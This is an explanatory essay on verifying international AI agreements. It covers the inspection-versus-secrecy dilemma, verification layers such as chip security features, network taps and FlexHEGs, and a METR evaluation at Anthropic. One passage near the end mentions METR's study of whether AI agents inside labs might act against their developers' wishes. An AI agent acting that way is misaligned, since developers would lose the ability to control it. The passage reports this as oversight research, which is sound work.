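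In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare*, Coe and Vaynman (2019) argue that the difficulty of checking compliance without revealing secrets is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Fear of secret cheating cannot fully explain why such limits are rare, because a state can prove that it is complying by giving the other side enough access.

In their model, state A inspects and state B is tempted to arm. Let τ be the chance that A detects B's arming in any one period. B complies only if τ is at least some minimum, τ_min, which is higher when arming is quick or would shift the balance of power a great deal. But inspections also show A how to attack B or outbuild it. Above some level, τ_max, A would rather exploit what it has learned than keep the agreement. B knows this and refuses inspections that go so far. If A cannot detect enough without B's help, an agreement is possible only when

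τ_min ≤ τ_max.

No level of inspection will work if τ_min, the lowest level that would deter B, reveals more than B will allow.

For example, if both states have the payoffs from the first section and a discount factor of 0.6, the formula in the previous section implies that B complies only if A would catch a breach at least 67% of the time. Keeping the agreement is worth 7.5 to A. Suppose A could instead use its inspectors' findings to sabotage B's data centers and race ahead. The table shows what this would be worth to A if inspections exposed few or many of B's secrets.

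| Chance of catching a breach | Does B comply? | Value to A of exploiting inspections (few secrets) | Value to A of exploiting inspections (many secrets) |
|---|---|---|---|
| **50%** | No | 6.5 | 7.0 |
| **60%** | No | 6.8 | 7.4 |
| **70%** | Yes | 7.1 | 7.8 |
| **80%** | Yes | 7.4 | 8.2 |
| **90%** | Yes | 7.7 | 8.6 |

A keeps the agreement only if exploiting the inspections is worth no more than 7.5. If the inspections expose few secrets, both sides keep the agreement at any chance of detection between 67% and 83%. If they expose many, A keeps it only up to about 63%, which is too low to deter B from cheating. B could offer A better terms to stay in the agreement, but B would then have less to lose from cheating, so A would need even stricter inspections. With these numbers, no amount of compensation would get both sides to comply.

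It would help if A could detect more breaches by itself. If satellites and spies caught 20% of breaches without any inspectors, the inspectors would have less to add and would expose less. Any level between 67% and 82% would then work, even in the case with many secrets.

Coe and Vaynman also prove that if inspections revealed only whether B was arming, some level of inspection would always work, no matter how tempted B was to cheat. A would notice any cheating immediately and could respond just as it would have without an agreement, so signing would not weaken it militarily. Many proposals for verifying AI agreements try to come as close as possible to this kind of inspection. In an online appendix, Coe and Vaynman show that their main results still hold when both states can arm.

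### Palaces, battleships and missiles

Iraq had suspended its nuclear, chemical and biological weapons programs by 1996, but it kept obstructing inspectors until shortly before the American invasion of 2003. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, attribute this to Saddam Hussein's fear of being overthrown. The inspectors needed to see the presidential palaces, which were big enough to hide weapons work, but Saddam lived in them. They also needed to question the office that had concealed the weapons programs, which also ran Saddam's personal security. The United States was supporting plots against Saddam at the time, and the CIA had infiltrated earlier inspection teams. Senior American officials took the obstruction as a sign that Iraq was hiding weapons.

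Between the world wars, the great powers limited their battleships by treaty but not their armies or air forces. A battleship took years to build, usually in the open, so each navy could count its rivals' ships without inspections. Aircraft were harder to count because civilian factories could switch to making bombers. Inspections might have solved this, but Britain opposed them. The head of its navy ministry worried that they would reveal the "bareness of the cupboard", and the British feared that France would then stop believing their promise to defend it.

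The 1987 treaty that eliminated American and Soviet intermediate-range missiles shows how negotiators can make it easier to check compliance without revealing secrets. In the early 1980s the United States proposed inspections of missile facilities at any time and place, then realized that it could not accept such inspections itself. Later it proposed continuous access to only one production facility, with a sensor that could detect whether a missile leaving the plant was of the banned type without revealing technical details of other missiles. Soviet leaders had meanwhile concluded that inspections would embarrass their armed forces more than weaken them. Each side knew that the other might still be able to hide some violations.

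Coe and Vaynman calculate that the arms races in their three settings make up almost 40% of all arming in the past two centuries, though the inspection problem did not necessarily cause all of it. The evidence for that link is strongest where officials wrote down their worries in private, as the British did. Iraq's case is less clear because the country planned to restart its programs once sanctions ended, which gave it another reason to limit inspectors' access.

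### What inspectors would see in a data center

AI resembles both the battleships and the aircraft. A very large data center is hard to hide, but the same chips can train a forbidden model or answer customers' questions, and a satellite photograph can't show which they are doing. *Dual Use Deception* (Vaynman and Volpe, 2023) examines how such overlap between civilian and military uses affects cooperation. The more uses a technology has, the more an inspector checking one of them is likely to learn about the others.

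Software is also easier to carry away than a missile, and an inspector who sees how a company trains its models could describe the method to engineers at home. Better sensors may not help if they collect secrets as efficiently as evidence of cheating. *Better Monitoring and Better Spying* (2021) describes this problem for small satellites and for AI itself.

An article in War on the Rocks, an online defense magazine, applies Coe and Vaynman's argument to AI. Some nuclear agreements worked partly because both sides accepted that they were roughly equal and equally vulnerable. The article warns that governments might see no reason to accept equality if one country could win a lasting monopoly on advanced AI. In the worked example, a possible monopoly would raise the value of exploiting an inspection, perhaps above 7.5 at every level.

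### Six ways to check

In *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from the research organization RAND, Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) look for ways to check large AI projects while protecting models, data and code. They consider only projects that use thousands of AI chips for several months. A government would declare what its chips were doing, and other governments would need to know that the declaration was true and complete, with no data centers left out. Baker and colleagues propose six layers of verification, based on published research and 18 expert interviews.

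| Layer | What it would observe | How it would protect secrets | Readiness |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Security features in AI chips** | Traces of what each chip has done | Confidential analysis of the logs | Some features are already common, but hard technical and security problems remain |
| **Network taps** | Data passing between chips | A device that both sides have vetted compares the data with the declared use | Could fit existing chips, but the strongest versions need new hardware |
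| **Analog sensors** | Physical signs of activity, such as power use | Secured computers re-run samples of the declared work | Could fit existing chips, but technical problems remain |
| **Whistleblower programs** | What employees have seen | Employees report privately, and only on set subjects | Could begin soon |
| **Interviews** | What employees say, and whether their accounts agree | Limits on what interviewers may ask | Simple, with precedents |
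| **National intelligence** | Whatever spies and intercepted messages reveal | None, since the target does not consent | Already exists |

The third layer works somewhat like an audit of a company's accounts. Suppose a data center has 10,000 chips, which gives it 300,000 chip-days in a 30-day month. Inspectors estimate from its power use how heavily the chips were used, then re-run a sample of the jobs on its list to check that they are genuine. If the confirmed jobs account for 285,000 chip-days, 15,000 remain unexplained. A forbidden training run that needed 100,000 chip-days could not fit into that month's unexplained time, but it could be spread over seven such months. Inspectors therefore need to keep records over long periods, which creates a 'theft risk because the records are valuable.

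The sampling also requires computers that both governments trust. The inspected government must be sure that its code will not leak from them, and the inspecting government must be sure that the results are real. Baker and colleagues list building such computers among the main tasks still to do.

They argue that each layer, if fully developed, could verify compliance by itself, and that several together would make up for each other's weaknesses. If each of the six had an independent 30% chance of catching a breach, at least one would catch it 88% of the time. But the layers may not fail independently. The whistleblower programs and interviews depend on the same employees, so a government could defeat both by keeping a project to a few loyal people. If the six were only as good as three independent ones, the chance would fall to 66%, just below the level needed for B to comply in the worked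 example. Each added layer also creates another way for secrets to leak.

Baker and colleagues expect that governments determined to cheat could get around the technical layers until research makes substantial progress. The layers that rely on people are closer to being ready, but nobody knows how well they would work against a state that threatens its own employees. The paper also warns that verification could concentrate information and power, and it covers only whether a government follows a technical rule, such as a cap on training computation, not whether the rule makes anyone safer.

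### People instead of devices

Scher and Thiergart (2024), in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*, consider what governments could do before the technology is ready. Their main answer is to give inspectors more access, letting them visit data centers, count the chips and install cameras to make sure no chips are removed. They think that with enough political will, governments could probably verify many agreements on AI even if they needed to start very soon.

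This answer raises Coe and Vaynman's problem again, because people who walk through a building learn more than a device that measures one thing would reveal. Many governments would probably accept having their chips counted, but reading the code to check what the chips are doing is much less acceptable. The substitute is therefore most useful for finding chips and least useful for the most important question, whether somebody is training a forbidden model.

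One of Scher and Thiergart's suggestions requires physical access but no access to code. Chips that train a large model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, while chips that only answer users' questions can send out much less. Inspectors could let chips communicate freely within small groups but restrict the connections between groups, so that the groups could serve customers but not efficiently train one large model together. Scher and Thiergart think this would need only minor changes to existing technology.

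They also describe "flexible hardware-enabled guarantees", or FlexHEGs. A secure processor would sit beside each AI chip, inside a case that might destroy the chip if someone tampered with it. The processor could save snapshots of the chip's memory and compare them with the declared work without showing the contents to inspectors. Engineers could probably design and test one version in less than two years and add it to existing chips. Baker and colleagues classify a similar device as a kind of network tap and stress that it still needs work.

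A processor of this kind could also control which other chips its chip may communicate with, and so interrupt a forbidden training run instead of only reporting it. This would make an agreement more likely to survive a breach. If other governments learn of a violation only after the violator has a powerful new model, they may feel they have to abandon the limit too. If the run stops early, they have lost little and can demand a correction. In the game from the first section, reducing T, the payoff from a breach, from 5 to 3.5 lowers the discount factor needed for compliance from 0.5 to 0.2.

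But a mechanism that can stop forbidden runs might also be used to stop permitted ones. A government would be unlikely to install such processors in its data centers if a rival could switch them off during a crisis. Baker and colleagues suggest requiring several parties to approve any use of verification tools for enforcement. That protects against abuse but would also let a violator's ally block the response. A government could still expel the inspectors and remove the devices. The other parties would know at once, but they would need another way to restrain it.

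### Who receives the findings

The choice of who collects this information affects who is willing to join. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, 2025) contains a draft treaty, written for the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, that would halt progress towards AI much smarter than humans. It would ban training runs that use more than 10²⁴ computing operations and monitor those above 10²². By late 2025, several openly available models had already been trained with more than 10²⁴ operations. The treaty would also bar anyone from keeping more than the equivalent of 16 leading late-2025 chips, worth about $500,000, outside a monitored facility. At first, inspectors would have continuous physical access to the monitored chips.

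The United States and China would be the first members of an Executive Council that governs the agreement, and a technical body would coordinate the restrictions and inspections. The draft's designers say this reflects where power over AI lies, and that a small council could change the rules quickly. They would let other powerful states join the council later. The agreement would also support each government's own efforts to verify compliance. The designers accept that sensitive information might leak, but consider an uncontrolled race much worse.

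The technical body could give the two governments all its raw data or only its conclusions. If it gave them all the data, neither would have to trust its judgment, and officials could not keep quiet about a breach by either government, the way the United States kept quiet about Israel's nuclear weapons. But each government would then receive the other's secrets, and Coe and Vaynman expect inspections to fail in that situation.

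Countries outside the council would be worse off. A French or South Korean AI company would be open to two larger competitors, and its government would see nothing of theirs in return. The two council members could also agree to overlook a violation by one of them, like A and B with their secret exemption. Other countries might sign anyway, under pressure or in exchange for access to AI, but they would have good reason to show inspectors as little as possible. The technical body would then know less, and its assurances would be less reliable, even for the United States and China.

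Sharing only conclusions would reveal much less, but governments would believe them only if they trusted the inspection body. Coe and Vaynman point out that a neutral inspector could in principle remove the conflict between inspection and security by reporting only whether a state complied. In practice, states may doubt that the inspector is impartial or that it can keep spies out. The United States reportedly infiltrated the UN commission that inspected Iraq.

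### Rules for nuclear and chemical inspectors

Nuclear inspections offer one model. The International Atomic Energy Agency's standard safeguards agreement bars the agency from sharing what it learns with other governments, except that it may give specific information to its 35-country Board of Governors. Agency staff may also see information they need for their work. The agency mostly reports conclusions, so other governments have to trust those conclusions or rely on their own intelligence.

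Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention routinely receive one another's declarations and general reports on inspection results. The convention protects secrets mainly at the inspected site. If one member demands an inspection of another's facility, the inspected government may cover equipment, put away papers and limit inspectors to a set of rooms that the inspectors choose at random. It must then make every reasonable effort to show in some other way that the places they did not see are not being used to violate the convention.

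An AI agreement could borrow from both. Every member could receive the declarations and a finding on each country's compliance, while the raw data stayed on secured computers in the country it came from. Members outside the council would then at least learn about violations by the two largest powers.

The precedents fit AI imperfectly. Knowing how a company trained its model might help a competitor train a similar one, whereas knowing how much uranium a plant holds does not teach anyone how to enrich it. A government can also cover a computer screen during a chemical weapons inspection without hindering the search much, but in an AI inspection the violation may be in the code on the screen.

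### An outside evaluator at Anthropic

In the second half of 2026, the evaluator METR tried something similar on a small scale. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), METR put the equivalent of two and a half full-time staff into Anthropic for eleven weeks. They held about 15 interviews and examined internal data on test scores, computing power, staff numbers and the use of AI. Anthropic did not pay METR, but it let METR use its models for free.

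METR concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025. METR would not have been surprised if the figure were closer to 1.3 or 3 times as fast. It guessed that AI caused perhaps 80% of the current acceleration.

Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from the published assessment. It left METR's highest-level conclusions about risk intact but removed most of the key evidence. METR kept the right to disclose the removals and say whether its findings depended on the missing material. It published a table describing the important evidence it could and could not discuss.

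Readers can therefore check part of the argument. One of METR's measures is Anthropic's version of an index that combines many test scores. By that measure, progress was 1.9 times as fast as before, but other reasonable analyses gave figures from 1.1 to 2.9. When METR included models from all developers, the figure was 1.4. These results leave plenty of room for doubt, and readers cannot see why the hidden evidence led METR to settle on about 2. METR adds that much of this evidence had several plausible interpretations, so an equally honest evaluator might have read it differently.

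Access also let METR compare Anthropic's public and private statements. In August, Anthropic reported that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version was less certain. Its central estimate was just below 2, which Anthropic thought was more likely too high than too low, though it found a true figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated that one of the company's main indicators implied 1.97. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the mid-July models posed low catastrophic risk but thought they had plausibly crossed the company's early warning threshold, a criticism no outsider could have made from the public report alone.

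Confidentiality does not always restrict reporting so much. Earlier in 2026, METR examined whether AI agents used inside Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI might act against their developers' wishes. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* states that, apart from exceptions noted in the text, the companies removed nothing important to its conclusions. The subject probably explains much of the difference. Evidence that an agent misbehaves is mostly embarrassing, whereas anyone who wants to speed up AI research can use evidence about what speeds it up. An agreement that limits the pace of AI development would have to rely on this second, more sensitive kind of evidence.

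Attackers can also target the evaluator. METR (2026) disclosed that attackers stole a key in March that gave them access to public AI models at METR's expense, and that others probed its systems in May and tried to reach internal data. METR believes they obtained nothing sensitive, and it has since spent more on security. A body that held secrets from every leading developer would attract much more capable attackers, including governments.

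### Who may see the redacted evidence

On November 27, Liam Byrne, the chair of a British parliamentary committee, asked Anthropic for the full METR report. Anthropic refused on December 4. White (2026), the company's head for the UK and Ireland, wrote that the missing information was too commercially sensitive to share. White accepted that this "makes it hard for others to verify METR's work" and called it a trade-off that the company continues to assess.

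Byrne (2026) replied the same day that this was a reason not to publish the material, but that the company could still show it to the committee in confidence. He asked for a copy on those terms by December 11. A treaty would have to make the same distinction between governments, inspectors and the public. Members of Parliament do not compete with Anthropic, but each additional reader makes a leak more likely, and few members could judge the technical evidence without expert help.

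A second evaluator with the same access might increase confidence in a claim more than a second audience would. If readers initially think a claim is as likely to be true as false, and each evaluator judges such claims correctly 80% of the time, one evaluator's endorsement can make readers 80% confident in the claim. Two independent endorsements can make them 94% confident, without their seeing any of the evidence. To check compliance with a treaty, the United States and China could each choose a team to examine the same data in a secure room, and let only the teams' findings leave it. If the teams disagreed, other governments would at least know that the evidence was open to dispute.

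METR's work was easier than such an inspection would be, because Anthropic invited METR in and faced no legal limit that the evidence might have shown it was breaking. An evaluator that depends on invitations also has a reason to stay on good terms with the company, although METR still criticized Anthropic's public report. A treaty could not let the inspected government choose its inspectors or remove whatever it liked from their findings. The nuclear and chemical agencies have shown that governments will sometimes accept such terms, but neither agency has had to inspect something that a rival could copy so easily.
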